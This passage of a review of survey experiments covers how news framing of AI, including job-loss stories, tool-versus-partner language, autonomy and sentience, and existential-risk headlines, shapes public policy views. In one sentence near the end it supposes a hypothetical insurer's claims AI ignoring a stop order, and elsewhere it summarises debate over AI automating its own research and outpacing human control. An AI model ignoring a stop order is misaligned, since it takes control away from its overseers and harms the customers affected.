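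Reading about the machines made Ladreit's respondents more worried about American jobs in general, but not about their own occupations. It also made them more likely to think that firms were justified in automating. The article may have failed to change their policy views because the threat did not feel personal, or because they did not blame the company.

### A worker's own risk

People worry much more about other people's jobs than about their own. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) surveyed 5,147 workers and jobseekers in the United States and Germany in early 2019. More than half expected digital technology to increase unemployment, but only about a quarter worried about losing their own jobs within five years.

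Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, tried to change how much people worry about losing work to automation. In March and April 2022 they asked 4,284 American workers and jobseekers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%. Half of the respondents then saw a figure for their own occupation compared with their own estimate, in red if the news was bad and in green if it was good. The other half continued the survey without seeing a figure.

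The figures came from a 2020 survey in which people in the same occupations guessed their own risk, so they measured those workers' fears and may be a poor guide to what machines will do. Some respondents read that the source was a study by expert economists at Oxford, and others that it was people in jobs like theirs, but the label made little difference.

Golin and Rauh's main analysis has this form, leaving out the control variables:

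preference = α + β · (saw a figure) + ω · (figure shown − own estimate)

An index of support for redistribution combined questions about taxes, unemployment benefits, early retirement and basic income. For this index, β was 0.06 standard deviations and ω was 0.22. Suppose a claims handler at Halden puts her risk at 20% and then learns that the figure for her occupation is 45%. The predicted change in her support is 0.06 + 0.22 × 0.25, or about 0.11 standard deviations. If she started at the median, she would move to roughly the 55th percentile.

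Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. People whose figure was at least 50 points worse than their own estimate wanted an average income tax rate 4 percentage points higher. Those who got good news did not systematically want less redistribution.

This is the best evidence that personal risk matters, but the estimate is not very precise. The 95% confidence interval for ω runs from about 0.01 to 0.43, so the true effect could be substantial or close to zero.

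Other experiments on personal risk found no such increase. In a 2019 experiment, Baobao Zhang told people their chances of losing their jobs to automation. According to Ladreit, this corrected their views of the threat to American jobs but did not change their preferences on redistribution, immigration or trade. Jeffrey (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, found that as respondents felt more vulnerable, their support for redistributive policies stayed the same or fell. Simple self-interest doesn't easily explain this, because people who expect to need help should want more of it.

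### Blame

Jeffrey's experiment also included rhetoric that led respondents to see the inequality caused by automation as unfair. This increased support for several redistributive policies, especially among more educated people.

Ladreit's article described a company that chose to replace its workers with machines, which gave readers an obvious target for blame. But readers thought the choice was justified. In Entman's terms, the article identified a cause but included no moral judgement, so readers made their own, and it was lenient. Knowing who made a decision does not lead people to demand a remedy if they think the decision was reasonable.

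The same leniency may make technology a weak issue for politicians. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) showed people in ten countries excerpts from candidates' speeches promising to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changes in consumer demand. Some excerpts added populist rhetoric, either alone or with ethno-nationalist rhetoric. Protection from technology won less support overall than protection from the other two threats.

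Offshoring may provoke a stronger reaction partly because it gives people a foreign rival to resent. This fits an experiment by Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik, which Ladreit reports found that job losses from trade led to strong demands for protectionism, while losses from automation had relatively small effects. But resentment of a foreign rival can't be the whole explanation, because a change in consumer demand doesn't involve one either. People may also see new technology as progress, or doubt that a politician can do much about it. In Borwein and colleagues' experiment, workers who felt vulnerable to technology responded to every type of message, including the plain promise of protection.

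In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 American workers a video of AI systems dealing with customers, doing administrative work and drafting presentations. Half of them saw a version that also explained how employers can train such systems on data collected by monitoring their staff. These workers were 10% more likely than the others to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring or storing data about individual work, but only 3% more likely to accept one for a ban on AI that automates core parts of a job. Explaining the surveillance therefore increased support for restricting it more than support for restricting automation.

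### Seeing AI do the work

A demonstration might persuade people when a forecast doesn't, because they don't have to trust an expert's prediction. In *What If You See It?* (2025), Anelli, Colantone and colleagues showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues report in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026) that the videos affected support for measures that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution.

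Golin and Rauh found almost the opposite: support for redistribution changed, while support for a tax on robots showed no clear trend. The difference may arise because workers who see a percentage learn that they could lose their income and so want income protection, while workers who watch a model do their work focus on the model. Each worker in the video experiment also saw a task from her own occupation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing AI at work from the effect of feeling personally threatened.

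Using AI can affect people differently from watching it. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* describes an online experiment in which Matthias Haslberger, Jane Gingrich and Jasmine Bhatia exposed working-age adults in Britain to generative AI, with 1,041 people taking part. Those who used ChatGPT did not come to see their own jobs as more at risk, and they became less likely to support government limits on AI. A researcher making a video chooses a task that the model performs well, but someone using the model may also notice its mistakes or find that it makes their work easier.

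### The same text, opposite reactions

Arntz and colleagues' experiment used a reassuring text, which explained that technology creates jobs as well as destroying them and cited a study that found no overall loss of employment from robots. Concern about rising unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations on average.

The text's effect on policy views depended on what people already believed. After reading it, technological optimists wanted less government intervention, neutral respondents wanted somewhat more, and pessimists did not change their views. The text also made pessimists less worried about unemployment across the economy, while it eased concern about personal prospects and inequality mainly among less pessimistic people.

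An average effect of zero can therefore include real changes that cancel out. If support for a policy falls by six points among a third of readers, rises by six among another third and stays the same among the rest, the overall change is zero. This may have partly happened in Menon and Zhang's experiment, or in Ladreit's. Arntz and colleagues' results can't show that it did, because reactions to an alarming text may not be the opposite of reactions to a reassuring one.

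### Does the story have to be personal or assign blame?

The table compares the main experiments by what the text or video added.

| Type of message | Experiment | What people saw | Effect on policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| General forecast | Menon and Zhang | Experts expect AI to replace workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | None found |
| News of layoffs | Ladreit | A company replaces staff with machines, compared with unexplained layoffs | None found on average for social policies, or for taxes and rules on firms |
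| Personal risk | Golin and Rauh | A risk figure for the reader's own occupation | More redistribution, mainly after bad news |
| Personal risk | Jeffrey | News of the reader's own vulnerability | Same or lower support for redistribution |
| Blame | Jeffrey | Rhetoric presenting the resulting inequality as unfair | More support for several redistributive policies |
| Blame | Cullen and colleagues | Employers can train AI on data from monitoring staff | More willingness to give up pay for a ban on monitoring |
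| Demonstration | Anelli and colleagues | A model does the reader's own core task | Support for restrictions moved, but not for redistribution |

Job stories may change policy views when they assign blame or make the risk personal, but the evidence for blame is stronger. The rhetoric Jeffrey tested changed views where news of vulnerability had not, and Ladreit's null result makes sense if readers saw nothing to object to. The evidence for personal risk depends heavily on Golin and Rauh's experiment, since Jeffrey's and Zhang's results count against it.

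A finding by Battiston and colleagues is a counterexample to the whole rule. A fictional politician's pessimistic statement about AI and jobs, which was not about the reader's own job, increased the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene. But besides forecasting job losses, the statement promised policies to protect workers and mentioned a fair transition, so it gave readers a remedy and a hint of moral judgement.

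Surprise may explain some of the differences too. If most people already expect technology to destroy jobs, they learn little from another forecast. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, the effects came mainly from workers who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought. An experiment that varied personal risk, blame and surprise separately, with the same policy questions for everyone, would be a much better test than a comparison of studies that differ in country, year and wording.

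Ordinary news coverage is poorly suited to producing the personal effect, because a nurse learns very little about nursing from an article about millions of jobs. Golin and Rauh's treatment was more like an online calculator where people enter a job title and get a percentage. Blame is much easier to fit into a news story, because a reporter can say whether the company was profitable, whether it warned its staff and who gained from the savings.

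### Support for each remedy

The results also differ by policy. Retraining is popular even when automation isn't mentioned. Close to 75% of Ladreit's respondents supported it after reading about unexplained layoffs, which leaves less room for an automation story to increase support. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, support for publicly funded adult training rose by nearly 10 percentage points after very bad news and fell by about as much after very good news, although these changes were not always statistically significant. Workers' own plans to retrain or change occupation did not change, which suggests that some people support public funding for training they don't intend to take.

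**Basic income** is harder to assess because researchers ask about different things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an experiment on whether chatbots can change opinions, used three questions, one about a payment large enough for basic shelter, healthcare and food, one about a payment of about $1,500 a month to every adult citizen, and one about a guarantee of enough income to live on. Golin and Rauh asked how large the payment should be if it replaced all other transfer programmes. Someone could easily support a payment that covers basic needs but oppose one that replaces all other transfers.

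Golin and Rauh analysed the logarithm of the preferred payment plus one, and very bad news raised this measure by 77 log points. On this scale, a move from $0 to $100 counts as much as a move from $100 to $10,200. A few people who went from opposing any payment to supporting one could therefore account for much of the increase, so it doesn't show that preferred payments generally more than doubled. Menon and Zhang, who measured support for the policy, found no effect.

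Almost all the evidence on unions comes from Golin and Rauh. Very bad news increased workers' stated likelihood of joining or staying in a union by 9.3 percentage points, and mildly bad news increased it by 2.8 points. Joining a union may appeal to people who want to keep their present job, whereas retraining means preparing to leave it.

The results for **robot taxes and limits on automation** conflict. The forecasts in Menon and Zhang's study did not increase support for limits, and Golin and Rauh found no consistent pattern for a robot tax. But support for restrictions changed in Anelli and colleagues' experiment and rose in Wu's. People may be more willing to restrict a technology once they have seen what it does to a particular job.

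Surveys without an experiment suggest a clearer pattern. In the OECD's 2024 Risks That Matter survey of many countries, people who feared losing their jobs to AI were more likely to support robot taxes and a basic income. Their fear was less strongly linked to support for unemployment benefits, and they were less likely to support retraining. This may be because they think AI threatens skilled work as well as routine work, which would make training for a skilled job look like a poor investment. In countries with generous welfare states, fearful people were less inclined to want policies expanded, except for robot taxes.

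These correlations probably exaggerate how much news coverage could change policy preferences by making people more afraid. In Golin and Rauh's control group, workers with no fear of automation wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing their jobs wanted about 33%. In the experiment, a figure 100 percentage points worse than a worker's own estimate raised the preferred rate by only 1.9 points. Fearful workers tend to be younger and less educated, and differences like these could explain part of the gap. But the experiment may understate the effect of fear, because people may not believe an alarming figure. Similar caution applies to Magistro and colleagues' *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (2025). Battiston and colleagues cite it as evidence from the United States and Canada that beliefs about AI's effect on jobs correlate with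 political preferences.

People would also lose more than income. In *What is Work For*, Jacobs (2026) analysed a Google DeepMind-supported survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. That share was about the same among low, middle and high earners. Workers who thought AI was likely to automate their jobs would leave for a somewhat lower income. Jacobs cannot tell whether the threat made them value their jobs less or whether more pessimistic people gave both answers.

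## AI as a tool or as a partner

When Halden's claims system refuses a valid claim, a reporter can write that the insurer "used faulty software" or that "the AI got it wrong". Critics of human-like language about AI think this choice of words matters for policy because it influences whom readers hold responsible.

Their argument starts from the roles each description implies. A tool has a maker and a user. When it causes harm, people ask whether the maker sold a defective product or the user was careless. Lawmakers already have remedies for both, such as product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, and rules on who may use a device and how. A partner acts on its own judgement, so people may blame it and ask less of the company behind it. They may also wonder how far they can trust it and whether it has rights.

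Both the tool and the partner framings have appeared in law. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI, as a product. In 2017, the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on a chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

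Grammar may make AI seem like a partner even when nobody intends it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verb such as "says" encourages readers to see its subject as an intentional speaker. (Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to nonhuman things.) The paper suggests the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence, while people still set its objectives and conditions of use. The term suits Halden's system quite well, since the system decides claims by itself and has no stake in the outcome.

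The tool picture doesn't settle which human is responsible when AI causes harm. Nobody sues the manufacturer when someone hits a neighbour with a hammer, but they probably do when a car's brakes fail. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that Americans tend to think of AI as an objective tool that improves life, and so blame harm on "bad actors" who misuse it rather than on the developer or the market. They also underestimate the need to regulate the industry. Calling AI a tool could therefore lead people away from product liability as easily as towards it.

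### The metaphors people choose

People also have their own comparisons for AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They surveyed about 1,000 people a month in all but four months between May 2023 and August 2024, and kept 11,790 usable answers. Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 categories.

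People most often compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, or to a brain (10% each), followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Fewer compared it to a child (4%), a teacher (3%), a friend (2%), a god (1%) or a thief (0.5%). If tools, search engines, computers and libraries count as instruments, they made up about 31% of the answers, while assistants, teachers, friends and children made up about 17%. No single comparison dominated, so a news story that calls AI a tool reaches many readers who think of it as something else.

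The share of human-like metaphors for AI rose by 34% over the period. Cheng and colleagues measured human-likeness by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". Metaphors also became 41% warmer, meaning closer to words such as "friendly" and "kind", while their association with competence fell by 8%. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons with computers and search engines became less common. The share of "tool" metaphors showed no significant trend.

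These metaphors were related to people's attitudes toward AI. Demographics, the date and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust in AI, and adding the metaphors and their warmth, competence and human-likeness raised that to 21%. But Cheng and colleagues measured trust and willingness to use AI, not support for any policy. People who already trust AI may also choose friendlier metaphors, so researchers have to vary the language to find out whether it changes what people think.

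### The same facts in human-like words

The most direct test is by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They recruited Americans with no background in computer science between January and May 2026, and analysed answers from the 815 who passed a reading test. Each person read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which choose what people see on services such as Netflix).

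Hou and colleagues made two versions of each set, changing verbs associated with people and whether the AI or its users performed the action. In one version, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The content was otherwise the same, which makes this close to equivalence framing.

Before and after reading, participants answered questions on five subjects. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself by responsibility for harm in short scenarios, such as a restaurant chatbot giving wrong information about allergies. They also said whether people might lose control of AI, whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how well testing can make AI safe, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues drew 13 outcomes from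 the answers and compared how much the answers changed in the two versions.

They reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. One hypothesis was that the wording makes no difference, and the other was that it makes some difference, probably no more than an eighth of the scale's width (half a point on a five-point scale). A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the data are five times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should then be about 83% sure that there is no effect (5 ÷ 6).

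Hou and colleagues counted a factor above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong evidence, and between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. The table gives the factors in favour of no effect for seven of the outcomes. Its third column gives the factors for language models if the expected effect is half as large.

| Outcome | Language models | Language models, smaller effect expected | Recommendation systems | Both together |
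|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| Developer's responsibility | 4.9 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| AI system's responsibility | 2.8 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| Loss of human control | 1.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Replacement of human work (six questions combined) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Safety testing works | 3.1 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| AI's effect on society | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 8.2 |

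When the results for both technologies were combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes passed the threshold for no effect. The exception, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. Ten outcomes passed for recommendation systems alone, but only seven did for language models. For language models, there is moderate evidence that human-like wording doesn't change how much people blame the developer, but the results for blaming the user and the AI system fall short of the threshold. The result for loss of control is weaker still.

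The third column matters because a Bayes factor depends on what the alternative hypothesis predicts. When Hou and colleagues halved the expected effect, only 2 of the 13 language-model outcomes still passed. They describe their results as generally consistent across such choices, and no outcome showed clear evidence of an effect. But the experiment is much better evidence against large effects than against small ones.

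The raw differences were small. For language models, responsibility rankings differed between the two versions by no more than about 0.06 of a place on a scale from 1 to 3. Before reading anything, participants had ranked the user as most responsible on average (about 1.8), followed by the developer or deployer (2.0) and the AI system (2.2). This fits the FrameWorks Institute's account that people blame users, although some scenarios involved deliberate misuse.

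A null result could also mean that people don't change their minds about AI in one sitting. To check this, Hou and colleagues gave articles about catastrophic risks to another group of 97 people. These readers became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The questions about testing differed before and after reading, which could have caused the drop in confidence, but the other four groups became more confident on the same questions. Reading about danger therefore changed some opinions, while human-like wording made little or no difference.

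None of the 13 outcomes measured support for a policy. The safety questions were about whether testing works, and people who doubt it might want stricter tests or see no point in requiring any. The experiment also doesn't rule out effects from reading such language every day for years.

### When the wording did shift credit

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with an image-generating program, for $432,500. A collective of three people produced it with code that drew on another programmer's work, but much of the publicity presented the AI as the artist. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) starts from this sale and reports that people differed in how human-like they considered such a system. Those who saw it as more human-like held it more responsible for the work and also divided credit differently among the people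 involved.

In one experiment, readers saw an AI system described either as a tool or as an agent. The agent description made the system seem more human-like. It also led readers to assign less responsibility to the artist who used the system and more to the technologist who built it.

This only partly supports the critics. Human-like language did change people's judgements, but it didn't simply shift the blame from people to the machine. If the same thing happened with Halden, readers of "the AI got it wrong" might blame the insurer less and the software supplier more. That would point towards product liability, which in the argument goes with calling AI a tool.

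Wording most likely mattered here and not for Hou and colleagues because Epstein and colleagues asked about the event they had just described. People who read that an artist used software to make a picture have already been told who made it. Hou's participants read general explanations of a technology and then judged unrelated cases, such as the restaurant chatbot, that were worded the same for everyone, so any effect would have had to carry over from one text to another.

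Familiarity may matter too. Few people had used an image generator in 2020, so most had little besides the description to judge by. Three-quarters of Hou's participants used AI systems at least occasionally, and a few verbs may have little effect on people with that experience. Wording may also shift credit for a painting more easily than blame for a harm. An experiment that changed the wording inside the harm scenarios would help to separate these explanations. It would also better resemble news coverage, because reporters usually describe an incident and assign responsibility for it in the same article.

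### Machines that act or feel

Unlike a tool, an AI partner might act without instructions or have feelings. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested these two qualities separately in four preregistered experiments with 2,702 Americans.

Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and summarises information. In the autonomous version, Corion turns itself on when a breeze cools the room and decides to stop doing maths and read about wind. In the sentient version, Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content for a long time. In matching versions, Corion could not do these things. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

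The first experiment varied autonomy, the second varied sentience, and the last two varied both. Participants answered questions including how harmful they thought AI was and whether they supported bans on certain kinds of advanced AI.

| Experiment | People | Autonomy: harm | Autonomy: bans | Sentience: harm | Sentience: bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Higher | No clear change | | |
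| 2 | 256 | | | Higher | Higher |
| 3 | 741 | Higher | No clear change | No clear change | Lower |
| 4 | 1,451 | Higher | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Describing AI as autonomous made it seem more harmful in every experiment, but the effect was modest and shrank from 0.28 standard deviations in the first to about 0.11 in the last. It never reliably changed support for bans. This is one of the more informative null results on AI framing because the fourth experiment was large. Its margin of error was about 0.1 standard deviations either way, so any effect on support for bans is probably very small.

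Feeling threatened may still affect which policies people support. People who saw AI as more harmful were considerably more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. But if this relationship is entirely causal, a rise of 0.11 standard deviations in perceived harm would increase support for bans by only about 0.06 standard deviations (0.11 × 0.58), which was probably too small to detect in even the fourth experiment. The story about Corion may have been too mild to produce a measurable change in support.

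The results for sentience are harder to interpret. Support for bans rose in one experiment, fell in the next and then stayed the same. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the release of ChatGPT changed the context between the second and third experiments, or that labelling autonomy and sentience as separate things in the third confused people. A simpler explanation is that sentience has no stable effect on support for bans, and that the two earlier results were partly chance. The fourth experiment, which removed the labels and had more participants than the other three combined, supports this explanation.

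Autonomy and sentience did both affect whether people thought AI deserved moral consideration. In the fourth experiment, readers were least likely to agree with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect" when Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient. Either quality alone raised agreement, and having both added little more. The partner frame seems to raise questions about rights, as the critics expect, though agreeing that AI deserves respect is a much weaker position than supporting legal rights for it.

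The choice of policy limits what these experiments can show about the original argument. A ban on advanced AI is drastic, and a story about one assistant may do little to change opinions about it. The tool and partner frames should differ most on liability rules, which Pauketat and colleagues did not ask about.

### Telling people who is behind the machine

The FrameWorks Institute, a think tank that advises campaigners on framing, tried instead to replace the picture of AI as an independent being with an explanation of what people do to build and run it. Between July 2022 and March 2023 it ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. It also held interviews and focus groups, the last in August 2024, and published the results in May 2026.

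The FrameWorks Institute prefers to define AI as a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data. A longer version adds that AI isn't aware or conscious as people are. In interviews and focus groups, some participants who had expected AI to "take over" seemed reassured by this and began to talk about a technology that people control. But the institute warns that the same definition could make AI seem objective and free of error, since it has no human failings.

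Other messages dealt with responsibility more directly. One described the people who choose the data, design the system, and check and use its results. A second version added that these people's biases affect the results. Compared with people who read nothing, readers agreed less that AI doesn't need humans, by 4.4% for one version and 6.2% for the other. One of these effects was only marginally significant.

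The metaphors were mostly about bias. A text that described AI as an "echo" of society's biases hardly changed the belief that biased AI can cause harm (1.8%). When the text also said that AI echoes the interests of people in power, the belief rose by 6.5%. Describing AI as an amplifier made people 4.0% less likely to think it unbiased. The institute recommends justice as the value to appeal to, because that message helped people see that biased systems harm communities of colour and people on low incomes.

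The advice on policy goes further than the evidence. The surveys asked about many measures, including the right to sue companies whose AI causes harm, independent audits of training data and a new federal regulator, but neither the main report nor its methods supplement gives results for these questions. In the report's interviews, some participants suggested more government regulation after reading about amplified bias, but they also suggested better training for programmers and media literacy for users. A few interviews can't show how common such reactions would be.

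The effects are also hard to attribute to framing because many of the messages explicitly called for regulation or corporate accountability. Readers may have responded to that argument rather than to how the messages portrayed AI. The third survey compared 14 messages with a control group on several outcomes, so a few false positives are likely, and the FrameWorks Institute published figures only for the messages it recommends.

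The data are also old, mostly from before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT, and a definition of AI based on finding patterns doesn't fully describe agents that carry out a day's work. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit published in August, nevertheless turns the findings into guidance for campaigns and policy advocacy. Its advice about public understanding has some experimental support, but it is unknown whether following it would win votes for an audit law.

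### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most developed version of the tool picture. They both describe AI and forecast its future, arguing that it is a tool people can and should keep under control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as a separate species or a future superintelligence, which they see in both utopian and catastrophic stories.

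Their case rests on the difference between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last stage is usually slow. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it, which took decades. Safety rules slow adoption further in hospitals and courts. If AI follows the same pattern, societies will see many of its harms develop and have time to respond.

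Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. Resilience includes better cyber defences, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of licensing and of restrictions on models that anyone can download. They think such measures would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone.

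The position has since developed as AI has quickly become more capable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect rapid improvement to continue. They still argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and more open-ended ones. They urge institutional reform and call resilience the most neglected defence.

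The main reply to the original essay comes from people who expect AI research itself to escape these limits. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that adoption is already fast, even in fields where people would expect caution, such as medicine and law, because individuals start using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. More importantly, it argued that a company that automates its own research doesn't need hospitals or factories to change. The company could go from building useful assistants to building systems far beyond human ability while most of the economy was still working out how to use the assistants, and governments that waited for evidence of harm would act too late.

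How much automated researchers could speed up AI research depends on which parts of it are open-ended. If progress mainly requires running experiments with measurable results, they could speed it up enormously, but if it depends on judgement about which questions are worth asking, the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe would slow it down. Computing power and the time large experiments take could also limit the pace, however capable the researchers are.

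The two camps agree on more policy than this dispute suggests. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both camps supported transparency, auditing and reporting by AI companies, and wanted governments to get better at tracking what the companies are doing. They also agreed that AI systems should not yet control critical infrastructure or make important decisions on their own. They disagree more sharply over measures that a government would have to take before the danger was visible, such as requiring a licence to train the most capable systems.

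This debate differs from the experiments on wording. In Chong and Druckman's weighted sum, calling AI a tool might at most change the weight a voter gives each consideration when she thinks about such a licence. Accepting the normal-technology forecast would change the values themselves, because a licence prevents fewer accidents if there will be time to deal with problems as they appear. Accepting the forecast wouldn't require her to stop calling her chatbot a friend.

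## AI as a threat to humanity, and the promise set against it

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much warning people would get. People also disagree about whether discussing such a catastrophe is itself harmful. Critics of the existential-threat frame say that talk of human extinction draws concern away from immediate harms, which AI already causes or may soon cause, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. If it is right, readers of a story about Halden's system ignoring a stop order will care less about the customers whose valid claims the system refused.

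### Doomsday as a distraction

A well-known statement of the hypothesis is a 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It appeared shortly after AI scientists and executives signed a public warning about extinction. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial's claim that such warnings work like "a magician's sleight of hand", drawing attention away from the real issues. It also quotes the editorial's claim that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

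*AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article by Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender, lists harms that AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. Hanna and Bender argue that research reports from AI companies "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". As an example, they cite voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in 2023. They call the commitments toothless and say they hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones.

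Hanna and Bender also think the danger is a fantasy, partly because they believe language models cannot reason, a description that fits today's models badly. But their point about regulators doesn't depend on the danger being imaginary, since a company could use a real one to change the subject just as easily.

The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by ethicists who criticise technology leaders for predicting disaster and reporters for inviting such predictions.

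These critics worry that readers might stop caring about biased software, regulators might hold hearings on the wrong subject, and funders might pay for the wrong research. The hypothesis could be true of only some of these audiences.

### The reply from risk management

The philosopher Huw Price answers the *Nature* editorial with a rule he shortens to "big bang, low bar": the worse a failure would be, the smaller its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing a crew of seven amounts to 0.00007 expected deaths, while the same chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 80,000.

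Hospitals already follow the rule when they accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible. NASA broke the rule in January 1986 by launching the space shuttle *Challenger* after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. All seven people on board died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the real figure at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights might serve as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for AI that could threaten the whole species.

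The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the subject aside, and they must be almost certain that the danger is unreal. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain when leading AI scientists were among those raising the alarm. One objection is that people could then block any project by describing a big enough disaster. Price grants that this is a reasonable worry in general, but says it does not apply here because the proposed probabilities of an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

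This is a good reply to "stop talking about doomsday", but a weaker reply to the distraction hypothesis, because a danger can deserve attention while talk of it still crowds out other work. On that point, Price mainly says that regulators will have to deal with both kinds of risk, that decisions made now may limit later choices, and that a coordinated approach would waste less money and effort. These are reasons to hope that the two concerns can coexist, but experiments are needed to test whether they do.

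### Alarming headlines and immediate harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on readers. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi showed respondents five headlines with short lead texts, either all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate risks or all about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the writing style consistent across groups, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Respondents then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were in the next ten years, and how significant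 their impact would be if they happened.

The table shows how far the existential headlines moved average ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks estimates that stayed significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
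| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction they could expect three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect.

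The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale, or about 6% to 7% of its width. On the ten-point scale, the rise of 0.31 was only about 3% of the width and was no longer statistically significant after the correction, so the five-point figures may overstate the effect.

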